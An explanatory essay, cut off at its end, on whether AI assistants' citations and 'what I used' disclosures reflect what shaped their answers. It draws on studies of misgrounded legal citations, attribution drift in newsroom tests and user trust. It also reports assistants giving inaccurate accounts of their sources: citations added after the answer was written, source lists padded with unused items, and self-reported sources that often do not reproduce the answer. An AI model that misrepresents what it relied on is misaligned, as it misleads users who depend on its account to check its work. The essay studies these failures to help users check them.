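Cohere's *Basic RAG* states that citations show which words in the documents "were used to generate the final answer". But Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a default setting, "accurate", in which the model finishes its answer before adding any citations. A citation added then cannot have shaped the answer, although the document may have. Cohere says this setting aligns citations with the text more precisely than the "fast" setting, in which the model adds them as it writes. The closer alignment helps a reader who wants to check a statement.

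In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied intermediate values from one run into the other, one place at a time, to find the places that affect citing.

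They measured the effect by how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop:

score = (preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 5 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one. If copying one value into the second run raises the preference from −3 to 1, the score is 4/8, which means the copied value restores half of the difference.

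The word "Uganda" in the question was one influential place. The question was the same in both runs, but copying the values at that word could restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the name there as one that also appears in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential, although they should have been if citing depended mainly on how the model had produced the answer.

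Van Dort and Heuss also restored more than 90% of missing citations by making the parts of the model they had identified 20% stronger, and removed 9 of 13 wrong citations by weakening the parts that citing depended on. The parts clearly affect citing, but adjusting them is far from a solution. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

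These results come from one small model and very simple facts. The irrelevant document was about a different subject, so one of the main differences between the two runs was that the name was missing from that document. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether the model checks anything beyond the name. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they cannot say how often the documents contributed.

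### Does faithfulness matter to the user?

For a single sentence, it often doesn't matter whether the assistant worked from the cited source or found it afterwards. People also write from memory and look up the reference later. If the caseworker opens the health review and finds that it supports the sentence about asthma, the letter is equally well supported in either case, and the council will care whether the evidence is good.

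Faithfulness matters more when a draft is supposed to represent a whole set of documents. Suppose the caseworker uploads five studies, and two of them find no link between damp and asthma. A model that writes the usual answer first and then matches sources to it may cite only the other three. Every citation would be correct, and the paragraph could score 100% for both precision and recall, but it would misrepresent the evidence by leaving out the two studies that found no link.

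The origin of a figure also matters when a document changes, because replacing the file will not correct a figure that came from the model's training or from an earlier version of the letter. Wallat and colleagues suggest that when the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. The caseworker can test this by changing one published figure in a copy of the health review, opening a new chat and asking for the same paragraph. If the paragraph still contains the original figure, the model did not take it from the file. If the figure changes, the test shows only that the file determined that one number in that run. The caseworker should then delete the altered copy so that nobody uses it by mistake.

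A tenant who receives a draft with a link to a 40-page court decision may be unable to judge whether the decision supports the draft. The link mostly assures the tenant that the assistant based its answer on the decision, and that assurance is false if the citation is unfaithful, meaning the assistant based its answer on something else. An unfaithful citation matters much less to the caseworker, who can read the passage and judge whether it supports the draft.

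### How well the tools perform

Lawyers were among the first professionals to get assistants connected to a large collection of reliable sources. In 2023, LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its product. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that product (Lexis+ AI) and two from Thomson Reuters (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). They registered 202 legal questions in advance, 40 copied word for word from existing question sets and the rest written or adapted for the test, and ran them between March and May 2024.

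The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was "misgrounded", meaning it cited a source that did not support its claim. Their example of a misgrounded answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted an answer as incomplete if it did not address the question or gave no citations for its main points.

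Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's product answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were incomplete, so nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

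All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 without access to a database, but many of their errors came with links to real decisions. Westlaw's product cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it described a real case decided by another judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the document existed.

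These rates describe products built on the models of early 2024, which were much weaker than current ones, and many of the questions were about disputed or changing law. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, so those questions did not inflate the error rates. The definition of a misgrounded answer is still useful because better models can also give misgrounded answers.

Journalists often work with a smaller, mixed collection of documents. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, including 150 news articles and 145 legal documents. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded files and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad overview to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. The researchers repeated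 the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, but 13% for NotebookLM. The paper's text gives the counts as 4 of 10 answers for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but these must have been swapped, because ChatGPT produced only ten answers.

Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's better result to its citations and advise newsrooms to prefer tools that require them, but their evidence is weak. NotebookLM gave 2 faulty answers out of 15, and the other two tools gave 10 out of 25. If all three were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. One person graded all the answers, and the products differed in their models and in how they handled documents, so something other than the citations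 may explain the gap.

The errors clustered within answers. Gemini's faulty answers contained four hallucinations on average, and NotebookLM's contained three, so a journalist who finds one error has good reason to check the rest of that answer more closely.

Assistants that answer questions about current news draw on a wider, less controlled range of sources. A 2025 study by European broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of such answers and sourcing problems in 31%. An answer could have both, so the two figures should not be added. They also cannot be compared directly with the legal and newsroom results, because each team used its own questions and definition of an error.

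### Overreach

In the newsroom test, the assistant often took a real document on the right subject and made a stronger claim than it supports. This overreach was more common than invention. Most errors involved no invented people or numbers, though a few answers contained made-up quotations. Overreach is harder to notice than a dead link or an irrelevant page because a reader who opens the source finds the right topic and many of the same words.

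Hagar and colleagues found that the assistants often reported an opinion without saying whose it was, an error the researchers call attribution drift. Similar errors appeared in the legal test.

| What the source contains | What the assistant wrote | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A senator's opinion about TikTok, given at a hearing | A plain statement that TikTok is dangerous | The opinion became a fact |
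| A company's announcement that it would recognise its users' intellectual property, described in *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognised the users' intellectual property | The company's position became the court's |
| A Missouri law against camping on state land, described in a decision that struck it down | The law makes such camping an offence | The outcome of the case disappeared |

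Assistants also described the documents themselves in ways the text did not support, for example by saying that an article was "written for a general audience". In one of the more serious cases, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as a response to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the cited document.

The position of a citation can hide claims that its source doesn't support. In one of its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the model to put citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long. If the caseworker's paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, the source may support only the last sentence. Even within a single sentence, such as "Surveyors saw mould in 11 of the 40 flats, which shows years of neglect", a link to the survey would support only the first half.

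Google's method should withhold a citation from that sentence, because the passage does not support all of it. Anthropic's method would show the surveyors' words beside the sentence, so the caseworker could see that they do not mention neglect. With a link to the whole file, the caseworker would have to find the passage first, and might stop checking after seeing the number 11.

Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, and who made the claim. It also helps to compare how certain the sentence and the cited passage are, and how many people or places each covers. Suppose the letter says "Damp is making the children in this block ill" and cites the health review. The cited passage reports that asthma is more common among children in damp homes. It does not establish that damp caused the asthma, and it has no information about this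 block. The caseworker can keep the citation and change the sentence to "Research has found that asthma is more common among children in damp homes."

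## Reading the assistant's account of what it used

A citation can show where one sentence of a letter comes from, but nobody adds a reference for the addressee, the tone or the decision to leave a fact out. Some assistants therefore offer a "what I used" disclosure, a list of the files, past chats, saved memories or emails that went into the whole answer. It is useful mainly because it can reveal material that should not have been used.

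Users often don't know what that material is. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. Most (84%) came directly from what the user had told it. An accurate memory can still go out of date.

### A letter shaped by an old memory

Suppose that in March the caseworker used ChatGPT to write about a different block and mentioned that inspection requests go to the council's Private Housing Team. ChatGPT saved this as a memory. In July the council gave inspections to a new Housing Standards Unit, but the caseworker hasn't heard. In December the caseworker opens a new chat, uploads the damp survey and asks for a letter. ChatGPT addresses the draft to the Private Housing Team and requests a visit "under your usual 28-day procedure". Every figure from the survey has a correct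 citation, but the team's name and the 28-day procedure have none.

OpenAI introduced Memory Sources in May 2026 for situations like this. When ChatGPT has used personal information, a list headed "Sources" may appear below the answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list can include past chats, saved memories, files, connected emails and custom instructions (standing directions written by the user). Here it might show the survey, the memory about the Private Housing Team and the chat from March. The caseworker could then see that the address came from an old conversation and not from the council's website, which is a good reason to look it up, even though the list doesn't show that the team has changed.

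The caseworker can then open the memory and correct or delete it. This changes only later answers, so the caseworker still has to fix the address in this draft. For other kinds of source, the user may be able to delete the chat, open the file or email, or mark the source as not relevant.

Removing the old fact completely takes more work. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting the March chat does not necessarily delete the memory, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. OpenAI advises users to remove the information everywhere it appears, including archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option only reduces future references to the information and does not delete it. If a fact has changed, correcting it is probably better than deleting it, because after a deletion ChatGPT may have only the old chats to draw on.

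OpenAI warns that the list may also leave out some of the factors that shaped an answer. For example, it may show some of the most relevant past chats instead of all those ChatGPT "searched and referenced", so a missing chat may have affected the text. If the 28-day procedure came from a second old chat that isn't listed, the caseworker may correct the address and still send the wrong procedure.

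Memory can affect a draft even earlier, because ChatGPT may use details from memory to word a web search. If its memory includes a note that the charity works in a neighbouring borough, it may search for that borough's housing rules. The letter would then cite real pages that support its sentences, but the rules would be for the wrong council.

Only the user sees the list of memory sources. ChatGPT leaves it out when the user shares a chat through a link, and a letter pasted into a word processor doesn't include it either. A colleague who reviews the letter therefore sees the address stated as fact, with no sign of where it came from. The caseworker can add the source in a comment, such as "Address came from a saved memory; checked on the council's website, 5 December."

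The caseworker can also test whether memory shaped a draft by uploading the survey to a new ChatGPT temporary chat and repeating the request. The chat can be started as "Unpersonalized", without existing memories or custom instructions. Any two drafts will differ in wording, so small differences are weak evidence. But if the Private Housing Team appears only when memory is on, memory is the likely source.

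OpenAI has tried to reduce the underlying problem. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that a new memory system, released in June, can update memories as time passes. That should help with a remembered plan whose date has passed, but it can't account for a council reorganisation that nobody has mentioned. The system also replaces the older list of individual memories with a broad summary, which can omit details. Users may find the list easier to check.

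### Selecting sources or logging them

ChatGPT's list is a selection, but a product can also log everything it fetched, or compute which passages are enough to produce the answer. To see how these lists would differ, suppose an assistant fetches 12 old chats for the caseworker's letter, and four of them name the Private Housing Team and influence the address. These numbers are made up, and in practice nobody could count the influential chats so precisely.

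| How the product makes the list | Chats listed | Influential chats listed | Influential chats missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the most relevant | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Logs everything fetched | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Computes a set that is enough for the answer | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A selected list is short enough to read, but the user cannot tell what is missing.

Ordinary software can log searches as they happen, so the log doesn't depend on the model's own account. But the log can miss memories and standing instructions, which the product may put into the context without a search, and it has no entry for what the model writes from its training. It also includes documents that the search found and the model ignored, so a document's presence in the log doesn't mean the model used it.

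An older study shows how much this difference can annoy people. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people, most of them researchers or industry experts, think aloud while putting questions to a search assistant and to Google. Seven people used Perplexity, seven used Bing Copilot and seven used You.com's YouChat. On average, Perplexity displayed five sources per answer and cited 2.58 of them, while Copilot displayed 4.46 and cited 2.80. YouChat cited all of its sources.

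Thirteen of the 21 participants objected to tools listing more sources than they used. Only 14 participants used Perplexity or Copilot, so these 13 were probably nearly everyone who encountered the problem. They felt the extra sources made an answer look better researched than it was. One complained that an answer gave "the impression of multiple sources" when it came from one.

The products behaved differently when Venkit and colleagues later ran 303 questions through them automatically. Copilot left 36% of its listed sources uncited, but Perplexity left only 8%, down from about half in the live sessions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. All three products have changed since August 2024, so the figures are only of historical interest. The complaint still applies to any log that a product presents as a list of sources used.

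Showing uncited sources can be useful because it lets readers ask why they weren't used. One participant noticed that the answer hadn't used one of the listed articles and asked why, since that article seemed more reliable. A product could avoid confusion by listing used and unused sources under separate headings.

### Computing which passages are enough

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) introduce BLIP, a method that looks for the source of an answer after the model has given it. They work with journalists who extract facts from police records, such as the names of officers who used force. One of these files is 35 pages long, and the journalists often read a whole file to check one name.

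BLIP looks for a small part of the text that leads the same model to the same answer. If T is the full text, Q the question and P the smaller part, P must satisfy:

answer(P, Q) ≡ answer(T, Q)

The sign ≡ means the two answers are equivalent, so "2012" and "year 2012" count as the same. Lin and colleagues call P minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

Trying every combination of sentences would take far too long, so BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they look to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the answer matches. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a faster search that halves the range each time. It then deletes sentences, often several at once, and keeps each deletion only if the answer stays the same.

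The obvious alternative is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tried this on 500 questions from each of five collections, including scientific papers and legal contracts. The sentences the models named were enough to reproduce the answer in 74% of cases with GPT-4o, 65% with GPT-4o-mini and only about 52% with Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason for caution about any assistant's own account of its sources.

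BLIP's passages reproduced the answer every time because the method keeps only passages that do. Their size and the cost of finding them are more informative. On average, the passages made up between 2.8% and 11.3% of the text, depending on the collection. Finding them took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

For two further sets of questions about tables, the researchers knew which rows each answer depended on. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, compared with 58% to 83% when the models named the rows themselves.

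Eight people then judged the results on four documents: a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. They saw either BLIP's passages, passages from an ordinary relevance search, or no passages at all. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the passages supported the answer, and assessed whether the passages contained everything necessary and nothing more.

| Measure | BLIP | Relevance search |
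|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 4.75 | 3.1 |
| Right amount of information | 82% | 21% |

One participant said the relevance search "looks more like a search result than provenance". Without passages, people typically tried about two keywords and skimmed 18 matches. The study is small, and its ratings measure usefulness, not how many wrong answers people caught.

A passage can be enough to produce an answer without justifying it. If someone asks when a paper appeared, BLIP may return an entry in that paper's reference list for a different paper from the same year. If someone asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the 3 alone is enough to produce the right answer but doesn't explain it. A passage can also be enough to produce a wrong answer. The caseworker's March chat, for example, would be enough to produce the Private Housing Team's name.

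The smallest sufficient set can also hide how widespread a problem is. In the example with four influential chats, BLIP could return just one. The caseworker might delete it and get the same wrong address next time from the other three. BLIP can look for several separate sets, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. Finding up to five raised the computation needed only from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

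Lin and colleagues tested answers to single questions, but a letter contains many statements. Two versions of a whole letter are rarely equivalent, so someone would have to turn each statement into a question and run the search again. If the model knows an answer from its training, it may not need any passage. The search would then find none, which would be a useful warning that the sentence isn't based on the caseworker's files.

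### What Gemini, Copilot and Claude show

ChatGPT's list is the most detailed of the four assistants' disclosures, judging by the companies' documentation. None of the companies promises a complete list of what shaped an answer.

| Assistant | What the user sees with an answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A list of memories, chats, instructions, files and emails | It may leave out some that mattered |
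| Gemini | A label for saved information or previous chats, and sometimes an explanation in the text | The label can be wrong |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A notice when it saves a memory | The documentation describes no list of memories used |
| Claude | Its searches of past chats, with links to those chats | The documentation describes no list of memory topics used |

Gemini's labels appear under "Sources and related content" below the answer. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes one called "Your saved info", and *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes another called "Previous chats". Both warn that Gemini may display the label incorrectly. A label could therefore appear on an answer that didn't use the source it names, or be missing from one that did.

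In January 2026, Google began letting Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos and other services through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Woodward (2026) says that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't. Users can also ask about past chats, with a question such as "Did you use any info from past chats" (9to5Google, 2026). The reply may help, but the model generates it like any other text, and Lin and colleagues' results show that such accounts can be unreliable.

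Gemini's "Try without personalization" option is a better check because it regenerates the answer without personalization, giving the user a second draft to compare with the first. Removing a fact permanently is harder, as with ChatGPT, because the user has to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from.

Google is unusually open about the errors that personal information can cause. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) reports that Gemini may miss a divorce, mix up past and future dates, treat a relative's tastes as the user's own, or assume from a receipt that someone kept an item they returned. Some corrections don't last, so a user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The caseworker should therefore check the address again in the next letter, even after correcting it.

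Microsoft shows "Memory updated" under an answer when Copilot saves something. From this, the user learns that a new memory exists, but not whether an old one affected the answer. Users can review their saved memories in the settings. Copilot can also draw inferences from earlier chats, a feature Microsoft scheduled for general release between mid-September and late October 2026. A related feature, communication memory, can draw on workplace sources such as earlier emails. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025), Microsoft planned to use it first for questions about people, so a request that names a colleague might bring in old emails.

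An employer can't use its audit log to find out which memories the assistant used in a particular letter. According to Microsoft, memory and personalization actions create no entries in Purview, its compliance software. Administrators can still search for the memories.

Claude comes closest to providing a log of what it used. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, searches of past chats appear in the conversation as tool calls, the steps in which a model uses other software. When Claude refers to an old chat, it also links to it. In the settings, users can read and edit each topic Claude remembers, but they have to work out for themselves which topics affected a draft. As with ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

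### What a useful disclosure would contain

A list of the sources used would reveal the old memory in the caseworker's letter, but not most of the other errors a draft can contain. Finding those requires other kinds of information.

| Part of the disclosure | Example for the letter | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Sources used | Damp survey; saved memory about the Private Housing Team | An outdated or irrelevant source |
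| Sources found but set aside | A July email from the Housing Standards Unit | A poor choice between sources |
| Things looked for and not found | A rule setting a deadline for the council's reply | An invented deadline |
| Assumptions | The council owns the block | A letter to the wrong landlord |
| Passages without a source | "Years of neglect" | An unsupported accusation |

The sources an assistant set aside matter because their absence is hard to notice. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling a research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field later came out as preprints and company reports, and the tool filtered it out for months without showing an error. Illingworth found the rule only after colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found.

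This is one person's experience, but it shows a limit of logging. If a rule keeps a document out of the search, the document never appears in the list of sources set aside, so the disclosure has to include the rule too. ChatGPT's Sources can show custom instructions, so it could in principle reveal such a rule. A note such as "excluded 14 reports that were not peer reviewed" would be even more useful.

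If the assistant looks for a deadline, finds none and writes "14 days" anyway, the reader can't tell from the finished text that the search failed. Venkit and colleagues recommend that search assistants give no answer when they can't find the information. In a letter, the assistant could leave the deadline blank and add the failed search to the disclosure. Venkit and colleagues also recommend separating sourced content from what the model adds, which would mark "years of neglect" as the model's own wording.

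Some parts of this disclosure would be more reliable than others. Software can record searches, including failed ones, without relying on the model. It can also compare each sentence with the supplied documents and flag any sentence that no passage supports, though these comparisons are sometimes wrong. Identifying which of the fetched sources the model used takes selection or computation. Only the model can provide the list of assumptions, so that list is no more reliable than the draft.

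The caseworker can ask any assistant for these five lists today, but without a log to check them against, the lists need verifying just as the draft does. They will be most helpful where the caseworker can confirm an item quickly, for instance by opening the July email or looking up who owns the flats.

### Privacy, clutter and false assurance

A fuller disclosure would display more private information. Of the ChatGPT memories in the sample Zannettou analysed, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. If the list under the caseworker's letter included a tenant's medical email or the caseworker's own chat about stress at work, forwarding the list to the council would be unwise. This is a good reason to keep memory sources out of shared links, even though reviewers then have less information.

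The caseworker and the reviewer probably need different versions of the disclosure. The caseworker needs to open and read the memory, while the reviewer only needs to know that the address came from a saved memory and whether anyone has checked it. A product could offer this shorter version for sharing, but none of the four companies' documentation describes one. Saving fewer memories also reduces what a disclosure could reveal. By default, Anthropic has Claude save nothing about topics such as health, religion or politics, though users then have to repeat such facts when they matter.

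A cluttered account is easier to fix. A log of 40 searches and 12 chats would take longer to read than the two-page letter, and the user could easily miss the one outdated memory. The product could show the sources used, the failed searches and the assumptions first, and let the user open the rest. It could also show the outdated memory beside the address it affected. With only a list at the bottom, the user has to guess which source influenced which sentence.

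False assurance is the most serious drawback. A neat list looks complete, and the caseworker may stop looking once every item on it seems reasonable. If ChatGPT showed only the damp survey and the March chat, the caseworker would be less likely to suspect that it had also used the chat about the 28-day procedure than if there were no list. A product could reduce this risk by showing how much it left out, for example "3 of 12 chats shown". The caseworker can use the list to find errors, but the lack of any item about the address is no evidence that the address is right.

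## Whether seeing the sources changes what people catch

Showing the caseworker a source, whether as a link, a quoted passage or a list of memories, makes checking easier but can also make it seem unnecessary. A link that opens the health review at the right passage can replace ten minutes of searching with twenty seconds of reading. However, a sentence with a citation number after it looks as if somebody has already verified it.

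A rough formula covers both effects:

share of errors caught = share of errors checked × share of those checks that succeed

Suppose that without links the caseworker checks 20% of the wrong statements in a letter and recognises half of those as wrong, catching 10% of the errors. Links to exact passages might raise the share recognised to 80% of those checked. If the caseworker still checks 20% of the wrong statements, the share of all errors caught rises to 16%. But if the links are reassuring enough to halve the checking, that share falls to 8%, even though each check is easier.

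The first effect is less controversial. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites evidence that people assess answers faster when given retrieved passages than when they search the full text. The small test of BLIP also suggested this. It is harder to learn how often people check at all and what they do with what they find.

### Trust without opening the source

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In the study, 303 people recruited online each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some participants got the top Google results for the answer, and others got web addresses taken from other people's questions. Both kinds appeared as numbers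 in brackets, so participants could tell them apart only by moving the mouse over a number to see the address.

The average rating was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between one and five could easily be.

Ding and colleagues conclude in their abstract that even random citations increase trust, but their results support this only weakly. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised the rating by 0.39 points compared with no citation. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less than relevant ones, a gain of only about 0.13 points over no citation. The researchers did not test that gain directly, and with groups of this size it could be due to chance.

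Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. They gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Doubt probably led them to look, as the researchers expected. The researchers treat trust as the absence of monitoring, as when a customer leaves a mechanic alone with the car. Ratings did not fall for the questions that followed irrelevant addresses, as they should have if those addresses had destroyed people's trust in the chatbot.

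The experiment measured trust, not errors. Nobody recorded which answers were wrong, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people. Participants read a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question, with a confidence indicator, a source indicator or neither. Both indicators slightly changed people's first impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. On medical questions, people were sceptical whichever indicator they saw.

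The caseworker never reaches that second stage, because nobody tells them which sentences in a letter are correct, so the first impression is the one that matters for drafting. In interviews before the experiment, one participant said a high confidence rating would mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The participant was describing the second effect, though for a confidence label rather than a citation.

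### People who open the source

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people accept wrong answers, which is closer to what the caseworker needs to know. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong answers. Their confidence in the nine averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than in the right answers they accepted.

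Checking sources helped some participants. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

In a second round, participants could use follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Across both rounds, they checked sources in 30 cases, including some where the answer was right. After checking, they rejected wrong answers in seven cases but still agreed with wrong answers in four. Checking therefore failed in roughly 4 of the 11 cases with an error to find, though this is too few cases to give a reliable rate.

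After the follow-up prompts, participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

The main experiment had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Half of its answers included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three clickable sources, in every combination. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

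| What Theta's answer included | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparison is therefore within each column. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, so they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources did help. When there was no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten.

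A letter or report is mostly explanation, so the last row is the closest to a draft with citations. In that row, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by only about six points, from 82.8% to 76.9%. That is almost the same rate as for a wrong answer with no support, but participants were considerably more confident, which is hardly an improvement for someone about to sign a letter.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but didn't open any. Without sources, the figure was 19.5%. People chose whether to open sources, so part of the difference may be that careful people open them more often.

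Participants opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers and got the question right in 37% of those cases, so they can have caught at most 9% of Theta's errors by opening a source. The success rate is surprisingly low, given that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. One possible reason is that the researchers picked three sources at random from a longer list and may sometimes have left out the page with the necessary fact. The citations an assistant gives in ordinary use may be worse than these.

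Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had one, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

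### Researchers editing an AI draft

These experiments used questions with one right answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, tested a task much closer to the caseworker's. In that study, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edited text that an AI model had written.

PaperTrail is a chat tool for asking questions about research papers. It splits both its answers and the papers into separate claims. When the user clicks on a claim in the answer, the tool shows the matching claim and evidence from the papers. Unlike ordinary citations, it can also reveal omissions. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

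The researchers compared PaperTrail with an ordinary citation display, in which clicking on a sentence showed the passage cited for it. Every participant used both, in random order, for two tasks based on four papers about missions to Mars. Each task was to improve a draft of about 300 words. The first draft compared the papers, and the second defended one of them against likely criticism. Participants could ask questions about the papers in the chat and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each task.

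| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

Participants trusted the model about half a point less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations. The low p-value means that a difference at least this large would be unlikely if the two displays had the same effect. But participants kept about as much of the AI's text with either display.

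Time was the most common explanation, and more than half of the participants mentioned it in their comments. PaperTrail took around 90 seconds on average to answer a question, so a few questions could use up a quarter of the session. One participant wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another did not believe everything in the tool's answers but considered them "close enough to complete the task at hand".

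Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer further explanations. Learning a crowded interface may have distracted participants from the writing. Participants may have distrusted the model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, so they left the text alone when no warning came. The display may also have made some people more trusting and others less, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. Consistent with this last explanation, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text when they had ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no relationship with PaperTrail (0.06).

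Another, simpler reason may be that PaperTrail analysed the answers in the chat, not the draft that participants were editing. To fix a weak sentence, they had to suspect it, ask a suitable question, wait for the answer, read the cards and then use the result to revise the draft. Marking unsupported sentences in the draft itself would remove most of those steps and might have had a larger effect.

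The study was also too small to rule out a modest change in editing. It started with 38 people, but the researchers excluded 12 for reasons such as rushing through the tasks or delays that kept them from using the tool. The participants were editing text that nobody would publish, about papers they didn't know. The caseworker knows the block of flats and has to sign the letter, and so may have a stronger reason than they did to act on a doubt.

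Lower trust is not a good goal by itself, because a caseworker who distrusts every sentence equally still doesn't know which one to look up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced how much wrong advice people accepted in at least some set-ups, but in general none made them better at judging when to rely on the advice.

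### What edit distance misses

The finding that behaviour did not change depends on how Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured it. They counted the fewest word changes that turn the AI draft into the participant's version, a number called the edit distance, and converted it into a reliance score:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

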